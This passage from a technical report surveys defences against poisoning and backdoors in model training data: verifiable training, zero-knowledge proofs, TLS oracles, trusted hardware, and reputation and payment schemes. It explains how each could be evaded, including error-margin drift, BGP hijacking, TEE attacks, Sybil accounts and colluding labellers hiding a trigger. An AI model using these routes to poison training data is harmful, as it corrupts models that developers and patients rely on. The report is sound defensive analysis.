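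A backdoor could need far less data than a 5% addition. One stretch of training contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues totalled roughly a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues accept that any test that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a difference of a few examples, and they say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance.

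They have suggestions for the other limitations. The developer could reveal only hashes at first and supply the full data on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. If the verifier lacks the right hardware, the developer could repeat a suspicious stretch of training and save checkpoints more often, until the gaps between them are short enough for the verifier to check. Neither suggestion would make 250 extra documents easier to find.

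### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer may be unwilling to show its data to an auditor, and there may be no auditor that both the developer and its customers trust. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for an auditor. The developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, such as a Merkle root, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It then proves that it knows a dataset matching this commitment, and that training on that dataset with a specified procedure and starting parameters produces the model with a specified hash.

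This gives what Allen and colleagues call computational integrity: the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. They also warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "zero-knowledge" for any proof that is short and quick to check, even if it hides nothing. A buyer with confidential data should ask whether the proof on offer keeps that data hidden.

The security of these proofs rests on mathematical assumptions, not on how many attacks have been tried. Their drawback is the amount of computation they need. Proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas neural networks use rounded decimals and operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is hard to express in that arithmetic. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), applying one general-purpose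 proof system to VGG16, an image classifier, would take more than a decade. A specialised method was 18,000 times more efficient, but would still take about five hours if the whole gain were in time.

Researchers began with simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) covers logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs several factors to predict a yes-or-no outcome. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that the paper showed such proofs to be practical for simple models but did not address the scale or structure of deep networks.

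*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special proof for ReLU and a way to combine proofs across layers and training steps without working through them in order. The 2025 survey reports that this system can prove the forward and backward pass behind one update within tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters. The smallest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues was 60 times larger. At 30 seconds per update, proving the GPT-2 run's 18,000 updates one after another would take more than six days even for the 10-million-parameter network. Proving several at once would shorten the time but not reduce the total work.

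Separate proofs for every update would also add up to an enormous file over a long training run. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) solved this with Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Each new proof covers the current update and shows that a valid proof exists for all the previous ones. The final proof therefore stays the same size however long the training lasts, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* explains.

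ZkAudit, another system for deep networks, lets a developer prove chosen facts about a model's training data or parameters without revealing either. For example, an auditor could ask whether a particular record is in the training set.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) said that the available systems were still far from proving the training of the largest models efficiently, even with powerful hardware.

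### Proofs for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since it uses less data and can leave most parameters unchanged. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) limit the proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* to small add-ons such as LoRA. They build a Merkle tree in which each leaf contains the hash of an example together with its source, licence and preparation method. Before training, the developer publishes the tree's root and hashes of the starting model and the declared settings.

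For each update, the developer proves that every example in the batch belongs to the tree and that the calculation followed the declared settings. The system then merges these proofs into a single proof for the whole run. It can also enforce quotas, for example that no more than 5% of the examples in a pass through the data carry a medical tag.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each update took 16.8 seconds for a smaller add-on and 31.2 seconds for a larger one, on a server with several high-end graphics processors. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second. The proof system requires training to use approximate arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models about 2% to 3% worse by perplexity.

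These figures need independent confirmation. The paper does not name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to estimate proving times for other models. It also reports 10,000 updates in one pass through the data, but its main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would give 3,125. At 16.8 seconds per update, proving one update at a time would take about 47 hours for 10,000 updates and about 15 hours for 3,125.

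The approximate arithmetic also leaves some room for cheating, because the proof accepts any update within a set margin of the correct value. Akgül and colleagues say that attempts to exploit the margin fail because the system enforces it at every step. But a developer who used the whole margin in the same direction over thousands of steps could move the model much further than one step allows. The paper does not report a test of this.

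### What each method would catch

The table applies the methods to a poisoning attack that uses about 250 documents. This assumes that the methods work as designed and that nobody has stolen a key.

| Method | Documents altered after the creator signed or committed to them | Undisclosed documents added during training | Poison already in the disclosed data | Poison in the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
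| Signed manifest | Caught when the developer checks the hashes | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the alteration came after signing |
| Tests by Choi and colleagues | Caught if the verifier has the original hashes | Probably missed | Missed by the tests, but the verifier can inspect the data | Ruled out, because training starts from random parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole run | Caught | Caught | Missed | Ruled out if training starts from random parameters |
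| Fine-tuning proof by Akgül and colleagues | Caught | Caught during fine-tuning, apart from the error margin | Missed | Missed |

Of these methods, only a zero-knowledge proof could rule out training on a few undisclosed documents, but it still takes too much computation to use for pretraining large models. A proof of fine-tuning covers only that final stage, so it would miss a backdoor that survived from pretraining.

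A verifier who receives the whole dataset can run filters on it or read samples, but one who receives a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the data, can check only the properties that the developer agreed to prove. For example, if whoever prepared the data tagged a poisoned medical document as general text, the document counts towards the wrong quota and the proof is still valid. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, writing that provenance capture "is only as good as what pipelines expose".

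It would help if the data provider, and not only the developer, supplied a dataset commitment. BigHospital could publish a commitment to the records it has authorised, and MediModels could prove that every training example belongs to that set. MediModels could then not add records of its own, so any false record would have to come through the hospital. This requires the provider to publish a commitment or signature, and most websites that hold useful data publish neither.

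## How oracles prove where data came from

BigHospital's website does not sign the records it sends, but like most websites it uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. TLS assures Alice that she has reached the hospital's real website and that nobody altered the page on its way to her. Oracles for private data are designed to turn that assurance, which only Alice has, into evidence that MediModels can check.

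### Why Alice could forge the page

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which Alice's browser and the hospital's server agree on secret keys. The server signs part of the handshake, and a certificate links its signing key to the hospital's web address. The server does not sign the messages that follow. Both sides use the shared keys to encrypt each message and attach a tag, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute. When Alice receives a page with a correct tag, she knows that the hospital sent it, because nobody else has the key and she did not write the page herself. MediModels cannot rule out that she did, because she could invent a record, compute a correct tag and encrypt both, and the result would look just like a real session.

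*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) shows that a zero-knowledge proof alone does not prove where data came from. A user could save an encrypted session and prove that it decrypts to a particular record with a correct tag, but they could prove the same about a session they had made up.

Websites could fix the problem by signing their data. Some already sign login credentials in a format called JSON Web Tokens, but Juels and Koushanfar say most private web data does not come in that form. Every site would have to upgrade, and each could then decide what its users may export. Three oracle designs work with websites as they are.

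### Town Crier: fetching the page inside a TEE

Town Crier, a 2016 system, moves the browser's side of the connection into a trusted execution environment (TEE). Alice sends the TEE the web address, the fact she wants to prove and her hospital password in encrypted form. The program in the TEE logs in over TLS, fetches the record and checks whether the fact is true. It returns the answer with an attestation showing which program produced it. The session keys never leave the TEE, so neither Alice nor the machine's owner can forge a page.

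This is fast. Zhang and colleagues cite about 0.6 seconds for an application that took their own system nearly 14 seconds. But MediModels has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine, and assume that the chip has no exploitable flaws.

TEEs protect a program from other software on the same machine, including the operating system, but their designers did not intend them to withstand someone who can open the case. According to Allen and colleagues, manufacturers gave up some physical protection in newer server chips so that TEEs could handle much larger memories. These chips use deterministic encryption, so identical data produces identical ciphertext. The TEE.Fail attack exploits this with a device on the connection between the processor and its memory.

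Attackers don't always need physical access. In the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw left old data in part of a register that the chip should have cleared. Software running on the machine could use this to extract secrets from other programs and forge attestations. With a forged attestation, an attacker could certify an invented record as BigHospital's without accessing the hospital's systems. MediModels could make forgery harder by requiring several TEEs to agree, but a single broken TEE could still leak Alice's password.

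Two TEEs running the same program may be indistinguishable from outside, so attackers can also divert Alice's connection from a well-guarded machine to one they can open. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to prevent this by proving which organisation the machine belongs to. That helps if Alice trusts the organisation to guard its machines, but not if the organisation itself wants to read her data. Allen and colleagues point out that the manufacturer could also issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, for instance at a spy agency's request, and nothing in the technical design rules this out.

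### DECO: splitting the key

DECO needs no special hardware. Alice and a verifier, which could be MediModels or an independent oracle, act together as one browser. Neither has the whole key until Alice can no longer change the data.

The handshake uses a fixed point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

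1. The hospital's server picks a secret number s and sends the signed value sG. Alice and the verifier both check the signature.
2. The verifier picks a secret v and sends vG to Alice. She picks a secret a, adds aG to it and sends the total, (a + v)G, to the hospital. To the hospital, this looks like an ordinary message from one browser.
3. The hospital computes s(a + v)G, the secret behind the session keys. Alice can compute only a(sG) and the verifier only v(sG). Their two values add up to the hospital's, but neither of them knows the sum.
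4. Alice and the verifier derive the session keys through two-party computation, a method of calculating a result together without showing each other the inputs. Alice receives the encryption key and a share of the tag key. The verifier receives the other share.
5. Alice logs in and requests her record. The verifier helps to compute the tag for her request without seeing its contents.
6. When the reply arrives, Alice sends it to the verifier, still encrypted. Only then does the verifier give her its share of the tag key.
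7. Alice checks the tag and proves what she has agreed to prove about the record.

Alice cannot make up a reply at step 6 because she cannot compute a correct tag until the verifier already has the encrypted reply. These steps apply to a family of ciphers that uses separate keys for encryption and tags. TLS 1.3, the newer version, uses a single key for both. Alice and the verifier therefore each hold a share of that key, and Alice has to commit to her share before she learns the rest.

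Zhang and colleagues prove that if the verifier accepts, Alice sent the agreed request to the named website and the reply had the stated property. The proof assumes that the elliptic-curve problem is hard, that part of the hash function behaves like a random function, and that the server is honest, with its reply defined as the ground truth. The proof therefore does not establish whether the hospital's record is correct.

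If MediModels is the verifier, it doesn't have to trust another company, but its customers have to trust it, because a dishonest verifier could work with Alice to fake a session. An independent oracle would be more convincing to them, provided it has no reason to cheat.

In tests on two cloud servers in the same region, the slowest application took 13.8 seconds to prove that a stock price had reached an agreed level without revealing the stock or the level. The zero-knowledge proof took almost 13 of those seconds. With the servers in Ohio and Oregon, the total rose to 18.6 seconds because the two sides exchange many messages. The proof that a student was over 18 took only 3.7 seconds to generate. Alice could skip the zero-knowledge proof if she were willing to show MediModels the whole session. Between Ohio and Oregon, that would leave about 5 seconds of joint computation, plus about 13 seconds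 of preparation that the two computers could do in advance.

Most users want to reveal only part of a page, and this allows a different kind of cheating. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to fake proof that he has more than $1,000 in the bank. He sends customer service a message that contains the text "balance": $5000, then opens his list of pending messages. The bank's server has now sent him that text in a genuine session, and he can reveal it without the words around it. Alice could do the same with a diagnosis if BigHospital's portal lets patients write to their doctors. DECO prevents this by making the user prove where in the page's structure the text appears. The verifier therefore has to know how each website lays out its data and which fields users can write in.

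### Proxies and network hijacking

In the proxy design, messages between Alice and the hospital pass through the verifier, which keeps a copy of the encrypted traffic. Alice can now have the whole session key, because a page she made up would not match the copy.

The copy is not quite enough on its own, because with AES-GCM, a widely used cipher mode, someone who knows the key can find a second key that turns the same ciphertext into different text and keeps the tag correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the three-party handshake and make Alice commit to her share of the key first. Their proxy avoids only the joint computation that would follow the handshake, whereas Allen and colleagues describe proxies as avoiding the handshake too. Anyone choosing such a product should ask how it stops users from switching keys.

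The verifier can check the hospital's signature during the handshake, but afterwards it can identify the hospital only by network address. An attacker can exploit this by hijacking the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If a network falsely announces that it can reach BigHospital's addresses, other networks may send it the hospital's traffic. Alice, or an accomplice with her session key, could then impersonate the hospital and send a false record with correct tags.

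Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks hard to carry out. They suggest placing verifiers in several parts of the world and withdrawing certificates when a hijack is discovered. Withdrawal would work for a proof of age, but would come too late for a model already trained on the data. Allen and colleagues recommend the two-party version when the stakes are high.

| Design | What stops Alice from forging a page | What MediModels has to trust, besides the website | Cost | Known attack |
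|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town Crier | The session keys stay inside the TEE | The chip, its manufacturer and whoever has physical access | About 0.6 seconds | Physical access to memory; processor flaws |
| DECO, two-party version | She lacks part of the key until the reply is fixed | The verifier, if it is another company, and standard cryptography | About 14 to 19 seconds for the slowest application tested | Quoting text out of context, unless the proof covers its position |
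| DECO, proxy version | The verifier has its own copy of the traffic | As above, and the network between verifier and website | Less than the two-party version | BGP hijacking |

Any oracle that reveals only part of a page risks quoting it out of context, and DECO's fix should work for the other oracles too.

Companies sell all three designs under the name "zkTLS", so a buyer cannot tell from the name which risks apply. zkPass uses a proxy by default and switches to the two-party version for websites that don't support proxies. Reclaim began with a proxy and is adding a TEE. Existing designs also work poorly for some AI uses. *TrustedARI* (2026) examines services that pass AI agents' requests on to other providers. It finds that the two-party designs either expose the request to the service or cannot assemble one from several fields, and that proxies do not support billing by usage.

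### Committees and the median

For public data such as prices, blockchain oracles often use a group of computers, called nodes. Each node fetches the figure separately, and the system combines their reports, commonly by taking the median.

Suppose four honest nodes report 100, 101, 101 and 102, and three dishonest nodes report 500. The median is the fourth-lowest of the seven reports, 102, while the average is 272. If the dishonest nodes had all reported 0, the median would have been 100. They can move the median to either end of the honest range but no further, because a median above 102 would require four reports above 102 and there are only three dishonest nodes. In general, the median of 2f + 1 reports stays within the honest range if at most f of them are false.

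Allen and colleagues give a stricter limit as an example, in which fewer than a third of the nodes can send false reports, or at most two in a committee of seven. The median can withstand three, but the nodes also have to agree over a network on which reports to combine, and common methods of reaching agreement tolerate fewer such nodes. Both limits assume that the nodes are independent. One company running four of the seven could set the result by itself, so some networks make operators deposit a stake.

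If all seven nodes are honest but read the same website, and the website is wrong, they all report the same wrong value. The median is then wrong too, and the perfect agreement makes it look especially reliable. Nodes can read different websites, but seven sites that republish one agency's figure are still one source. Attackers have made money by manipulating the sources of price feeds without corrupting any nodes.

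A committee is even less help with Alice's record, because BigHospital is the only source and a committee can't take the median of a written diagnosis. Several independent verifiers could each check her session, which would protect MediModels against a dishonest verifier, but they would all certify the same hospital record even if it was wrong.

### Props for the health-records example

Juels and Koushanfar's protected pipelines, or props, join an oracle to a computer that can prove what it did with the data. For training, the pipeline would work like this:

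1. Before sending anything, Alice's app gets an attestation from MediModels' TEE. It shows that the TEE runs the agreed training software and that only the finished model will come out. The software could also guarantee that it deletes the records afterwards.
2. The app logs in to BigHospital, fetches the record through an oracle and sends it to the TEE in encrypted form.
3. The TEE trains the model on the records of all the patients who took part.
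4. It outputs the model with an attestation that names the approved data sources and the training software.

Because the TEE trains the model itself, a participant cannot send it a doctored model update, as it could in federated learning. MediModels never sees the records, although other research shows that people can sometimes extract training data from a finished model.

Alice may want to remove her name and address first. She can apply a filter, and the oracle then proves that the shortened record came from applying that filter to a genuine one. MediModels can keep a list of filters it accepts, and it should choose them carefully. If a filter let Alice delete any line, she could delete a diagnosis, and the misleading record would still have a valid proof.

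Props could also make Sybil attacks harder. Allen and colleagues suggest using private web accounts to identify people, since someone who can log in to a bank or hospital account in a given name probably is that person. They mainly want to limit how often each person can query a model, which a system can do without revealing who the person is. MediModels could apply the same method to training and accept only one record per patient. An outsider would then need 250 patient accounts to contribute 250 poisoned records, the number that worked in the pretraining experiments. The limit would not stop an insider who could edit the hospital's database.

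A prop can also prove how a trained model reached a result. Suppose Alice wants to join a drug trial that accepts patients with a high risk score. She fetches her record X from BigHospital and runs MediModels' model M on it to get a score Y. She then sends the trial's organisers the score and a proof that Y = M(X) and that X came from BigHospital, without revealing the record.

They also need to know which model produced the score. Juels and Koushanfar call for a "pinned" model, one with a fixed specification and a way to prove that the result came from it. An exact specification covers the model's settings, its random seeds and any processing before or after it runs. A looser one might name only an online service such as ChatGPT, but the company that runs the service can change the model without telling anyone. Alice could run the model on her own phone, but its parameters would then be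 practically public, and an attacker could study them.

The pipeline works without BigHospital's cooperation, so it matters whether Alice is legally allowed to export her record. Juels and Koushanfar note that EU data-protection law and the US 21st Century Cures Act give patients rights over their own records. Zhang and colleagues warn that, with other kinds of data, users and oracles that break a website's terms of service may face civil penalties.

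The components are available, but Juels and Koushanfar wrote in 2024 that props did not yet exist. They report no experiment in which a prop kept poisoned data out of a model. Much of the writing on the subject comes from a small group of people. Juels co-wrote the papers on Town Crier, DECO and props, and is one of the two editors of the survey by Allen and colleagues. The DECO paper discloses that he advised Chainlink, a company that has since turned Town Crier and DECO into products. None of this affects the mathematical proofs, but independent tests of whether props limit poisoning would be valuable.

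### What the protection costs

Allen and colleagues report much lower overhead for TEEs than for the alternatives. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which extends a TEE to graphics processors, added less than 7% overhead when running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero with 70 billion.

Purely cryptographic methods are far slower. In one benchmark, proving a single result from a network with about 18 million parameters took around a minute on a powerful server. Another system lets several parties run a model together without revealing their data to one another, but it takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than 16 hours.

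The 7% figure applies only to running a finished model, and the survey gives no comparable figure for training. According to the survey, encrypting data as it moves in and out of the protected hardware can add substantial overhead, and training at scale is an open problem. The alternative, a zero-knowledge proof of training, is still too slow for large models.

In practice, a developer who wants to build a prop for a large model today has to use TEEs, despite their weaknesses. MediModels or its cloud provider would have physical access to the machine that holds the patients' records, and current TEEs protect least against that kind of access. The operator could also stop the TEE and restart it from an earlier saved state, erasing whatever happened in between. MediModels might do this to drop records it disliked from a training run. Researchers have built systems in which several TEEs track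 one another's progress to prevent this, but according to Allen and colleagues, designs that use a blockchain for the same purpose are often flawed.

### How much freedom an attacker keeps

With a prop, Alice can send MediModels only what BigHospital's website will show her, instead of any file she likes. This surely limits her, but nobody has measured by how much. According to Allen and colleagues, a good measure will differ between fields. For a bank statement, it depends on which transactions customers can make and how the bank reports them.

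The number of possible inputs would be a poor measure of how well an oracle restricts an attacker. Suppose a bank statement includes a 20-character message from whoever sends a payment. Using only letters and spaces, a sender can write about 4 × 10²⁸ different messages. That is a tiny fraction of all possible files, but it may be all an attacker needs, because a backdoor can respond to one short phrase. Bob could ask a friend to send him a dollar with that phrase attached, and the oracle would correctly certify the statement.

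The effort an attack requires might be more informative. If an attack on MediModels needs 250 poisoned records from BigHospital, a patient who invents symptoms would have to attend an appointment for each one, but a clerk with access to the database might add them all in an afternoon. The source's safety depends on the easiest route, which may have nothing to do with the web connection that the oracle checks.

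Researchers could test this by letting one group of attackers submit any file, restricting another to records that a realistic hospital system would produce, and comparing how many submissions each group needs to plant the same backdoor. According to Allen and colleagues, most research on manipulated inputs has not considered such limits.

Filters may be as useful for security as for privacy. If the bank's message field is irrelevant to the loan, the lender can insist on a filter that removes it, so an attacker can no longer use it. Hospital records are harder to trim, because the doctor's free-text notes may be the most informative part.

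### Is a trustworthy source a good proxy?

Allen and colleagues argue that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. This argument works best where the source's own records determine the answer. Alice's bank balance is, for most purposes, the amount recorded in the bank's ledger. Whether a university awarded her a degree likewise depends on the university's own decision. In these cases, proof that the data came from the source is close to proof that it is true.

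A diagnosis is different, because it describes Alice's body and the hospital can be wrong about that. Even simple facts may have a weak basis. In the age test by Zhang and colleagues, the student proves that a university website lists a birth date more than 18 years ago. The proof is equally valid whether the university copied the date from a passport or the student typed it into a form.

Reliability is also an average that poisoning barely changes. If an attacker planted 250 false records among a million otherwise perfect ones, BigHospital's data would still be 99.975% accurate. A good general record makes a randomly chosen item likely to be true, but it doesn't rule out a small number of false items that an attacker chose deliberately.

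Using a source in this way can also make it less reliable. Juels and Koushanfar suggest that developers could pay patients for their records or give them a share in the finished model. Either incentive would give patients a new reason to invent symptoms, so the hospital's past accuracy would be a poorer guide to its future accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem of incorrect sources by pointing out that online services already depend on one another in complicated ways and that oracles can consult several sources. This is a reasonable answer for prices, but a private record with only one holder can't be compared with other sources. MediModels would need other evidence about the hospital, such as the results of an independent check on a sample of its earlier records.

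## The theory of reputation and payment for honest data

Suppose MediModels checks a sample from every batch of records that BigHospital sends. It can turn the results into a reputation score and use payments or a deposit to make honesty the hospital's most profitable choice. These methods concern how a source behaves, which an oracle does not. But they work only if somebody notices bad data, or if other people hold data to compare it with.

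### A score from past conduct

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a simple formula based on counts of good and bad reports:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A supplier's score is the number of good reports plus 1, divided by the total number of reports plus 2. A new supplier starts at 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad report scores 8/10, or 0.8. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that every possible rate of good batches is equally likely before any reports arrive. Under that assumption, the score is the expected chance that the next batch will be good.

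A supplier with 98 good reports and no bad ones scores 99/100, or 0.99. An attacker can earn that score with 98 honest batches, then rely on it when supplying a batch that contains 250 poisoned documents. If MediModels notices, the score drops only to 99/101, or 0.98. If it doesn't notice, it counts the poisoned batch as good and the score rises.

The formula assumes that each batch has the same independent chance of being bad, which is wrong for a supplier who chooses when to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other and making some honest sales.

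One adjustment is to give older reports less weight. If each report counts 90% as much as the one after it, the reports in a long record add up to a weight of about 10, however many there are. A perfect record then scores 11/12, or 0.92, and one bad batch cuts this to 0.83. But the supplier also recovers sooner, because after 20 more good batches the bad one has only 12% of its original weight. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions, so that nobody can build a reputation on trivial sales. That would have helped with the painting, but it helps less with training data, where a small, cheap batch can do a lot of harm.

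### Discarding a bad name

A supplier with a bad score can open a new account and start again at 0.5. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. When players cannot change their names, they can keep up almost full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can take new names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

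Players could respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they are established themselves. An old name is then valuable enough that nobody wants to abandon it. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, average gains are about 95% of what full cooperation would give. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when there are many players and a small chance of mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore have to accept some loss as long as players can easily change names.

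MediModels could collect dues by paying less for a new supplier's first batches, or by testing them for months before using any. A small clinic would find either harder to accept than a large hospital would. Dues deter only people who want to keep trading, and a poisoner who needs to succeed only once may not care what happens to the name afterwards.

Another defence is to make new names harder to get. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, mentions systems that require some computation for each new account, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Friedman and Resnick considered cash fees and found that the right fee depends on how rich the players are. In their example, a dollar is worth 0.01 points to a wealthy player and a full point to a poor one. Cheating gains 1 extra point, so only a fee of about $100 will deter the wealthy player. The same fee would take 100 points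 from the poor player, who would be joining a game worth about 10. Poisoners with a rich backer are in the wealthy player's position.

Identity checks avoid this problem but take away people's privacy. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise, in which an intermediary gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. In their illustration, the applicant seals a letter containing her new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. The intermediary then knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one. Cryptography can do the same electronically.

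The intermediary still has to know that two applicants are not the same person. Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested "pseudonym parties", an early form of what developers now call proof of personhood. People turn up in person and each gets one online identity. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. An attacker would have to recruit real accomplices, though the method would not test whether participants are honest. Hospitals are easier to identify because there are few of them and most have licences. MediModels would have no practical way to run such checks on anonymous web authors.

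### Fake accounts that vouch for one another

When suppliers and buyers rate one another, an attacker can create accounts that give each other good ratings. Jøsang and Ismail propose giving less weight to ratings from people with poor reputations, but those reputations also depend on ratings. Some ways of combining ratings can never withstand this attack.

The main result, which Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005, is that an attacker can use fake accounts to manipulate any symmetric reputation system except a useless one that gives everybody the same score. A symmetric system gives each participant one public score, based only on the pattern of ratings and not on names. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof. An attacker who is not at the top of the ranking makes a fake copy of every participant and every rating, and joins the copy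 to the real network through their own account. The two halves now have the same pattern. Since the system ignores names, the fake copy of the top participant must score exactly as well as the real one, so the attacker controls an account that is level with someone who used to be ahead.

Tang's example with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early rankings, shows how little effort this can take. In a network of three web pages, the owner of one page could raise its score from 0.21 to 0.41 by adding a single fake page and removing its link to a real one. With unlimited fake pages, the score could reach 0.5.

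A reputation system can stop suppliers from raising their scores with fake accounts by measuring trust from a particular starting point. The max-flow method treats each rating as a pipe with a capacity, and a supplier's score is the most that can flow to it from whoever is asking. Suppose MediModels trusts BigHospital up to 10 units and BigHospital trusts a laboratory up to 3. The laboratory then scores 3 from MediModels' point of view. Any fake accounts the laboratory creates are downstream of it, so they cannot increase the flow that reaches it.

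The laboratory could still damage a rival by withdrawing its own rating of that rival. Scoring suppliers only by the number of steps in the shortest chain of trust also prevents this, but it ignores most of the ratings. Tang also found that, among the other methods he compared, those that were harder to manipulate used less of the available information.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out a further weakness of max-flow in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Cheng and Friedman asked whether any single fake account could gain a better score, but an attacker can also benefit from the accounts' combined score. If the laboratory vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, each can score 3, the same as the laboratory itself. If MediModels let every supplier with a score of 3 contribute 100 documents, the laboratory could send 100,000 through them. To prevent this, MediModels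 would have to set one combined limit for the laboratory and everyone it vouches for.

### Estimating reliability without the answers

All these scores start from someone's reports about a batch. Often nobody knows whether a particular label is right, for example whether a scan shows a tumour. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each labeller's accuracy from the labellers' answers alone.

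One method for estimating labellers' reliability starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A good labeller can outweigh the majority. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and "tumour" and "no tumour" are equally likely beforehand. If the first answers "tumour" and the others "no tumour", the odds of a tumour are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1.

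Agreement between labellers can reveal how accurate each one is. In a simplified example, the first of three labellers agrees with each of the other two on 58% of scans, and those two, who are less accurate, agree with each other on 52%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If the labellers make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is correct, each of these numbers is the product of two labellers' values of 2p − 1, where p is a labeller's accuracy. For the first labeller, the square of 2p − 1 is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, which gives p = 0.9. An accuracy of 0.1 would fit equally well, so the method also has to assume that labellers are usually better than chance.

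The method works only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. Suppose one person runs both of the weaker accounts and always gives the same answer from each, still agreeing with the good labeller on 58% of scans. The same calculation now gives both accounts an accuracy of 100% and the good labeller 58%. Even without fake accounts, the method would miss someone who labels 10,000 scans correctly and mislabels 50 that contain a trigger, because their average accuracy would still be about 99.5%.

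### Paying for agreement

Dawid and Skene's method measures labellers who are doing their best, but a labeller who earns the same for a careless guess may not make the effort. Peer prediction, which *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, tries to solve this by tying a labeller's pay to other people's reports.

Paying people whenever their reports agree does not ensure honesty. Suppose 10% of scans show a disease, and two clinicians each read a scan correctly 80% of the time. Because the disease is rare, a clinician who sees it on a scan should expect her colleague to report it only 38% of the time. If she earns $1 for a match, she does better by reporting "healthy".

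The buyer can correct this by paying more for matches on rarer answers. Honest clinicians would report the disease on 26% of scans, so the buyer pays 1/0.26, or $3.85, for a match on "disease" and 1/0.74, or $1.35, for a match on "healthy". If the other clinician is honest, a clinician who sees the disease expects $1.48 for reporting "disease" and $0.83 for reporting "healthy". One who sees a healthy scan expects $1.06 for reporting "healthy" and $0.83 for reporting "disease". Each therefore earns more, on average, by reporting honestly.

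If both clinicians report "disease" every time, that is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Both then earn $3.85 per scan without looking at any of the scans, over three times what honesty pays.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove the reward for constant answers. The buyer pays for agreement on the same scan and subtracts agreement between reports on different scans. Two clinicians who each repeat one answer for every scan agree equally often in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. The table gives the average pay per scan for each clinician in this example.

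| What both clinicians do | $1 for any match | More for rarer matches | Same-scan agreement minus different-scan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | $0.68 | $1.17 | $0.06 |
| Always report "healthy" | $1.00 | $1.35 | $0 |
| Always report "disease" | $1.00 | $3.85 | $0 |
| Report "disease" when the file number is even | $1.00 | $2.60 | $0.50 |

The last row shows a problem with all three payments. Clinicians who label by the file number agree perfectly on each scan and only half the time on different scans, so they earn about eight times as much as honest ones. Any feature that both clinicians can see and that is easier to read than the disease can be exploited in the same way. One such feature is a backdoor trigger, since an attacker who controls two accounts can easily have both label every scan that contains it healthy.

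Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to choose an answer and 20% do, those who chose it earn a bonus of log 2. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence that it is common, so they expect others to underestimate how many people share it. Each respondent therefore sees their true opinion as the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. The buyer does not need to know beforehand how people's answers relate to one another, but does need many respondents. The method suits questions of opinion, such as which of two answers reads better, more than questions about Alice's medical history, on which nobody else has an opinion.

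Privacy complicates this further, because people may lie to protect themselves rather than to earn more. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification*, this changes both the payments needed to get honest data and the trade-off between cost and accuracy.

### Buying whole datasets

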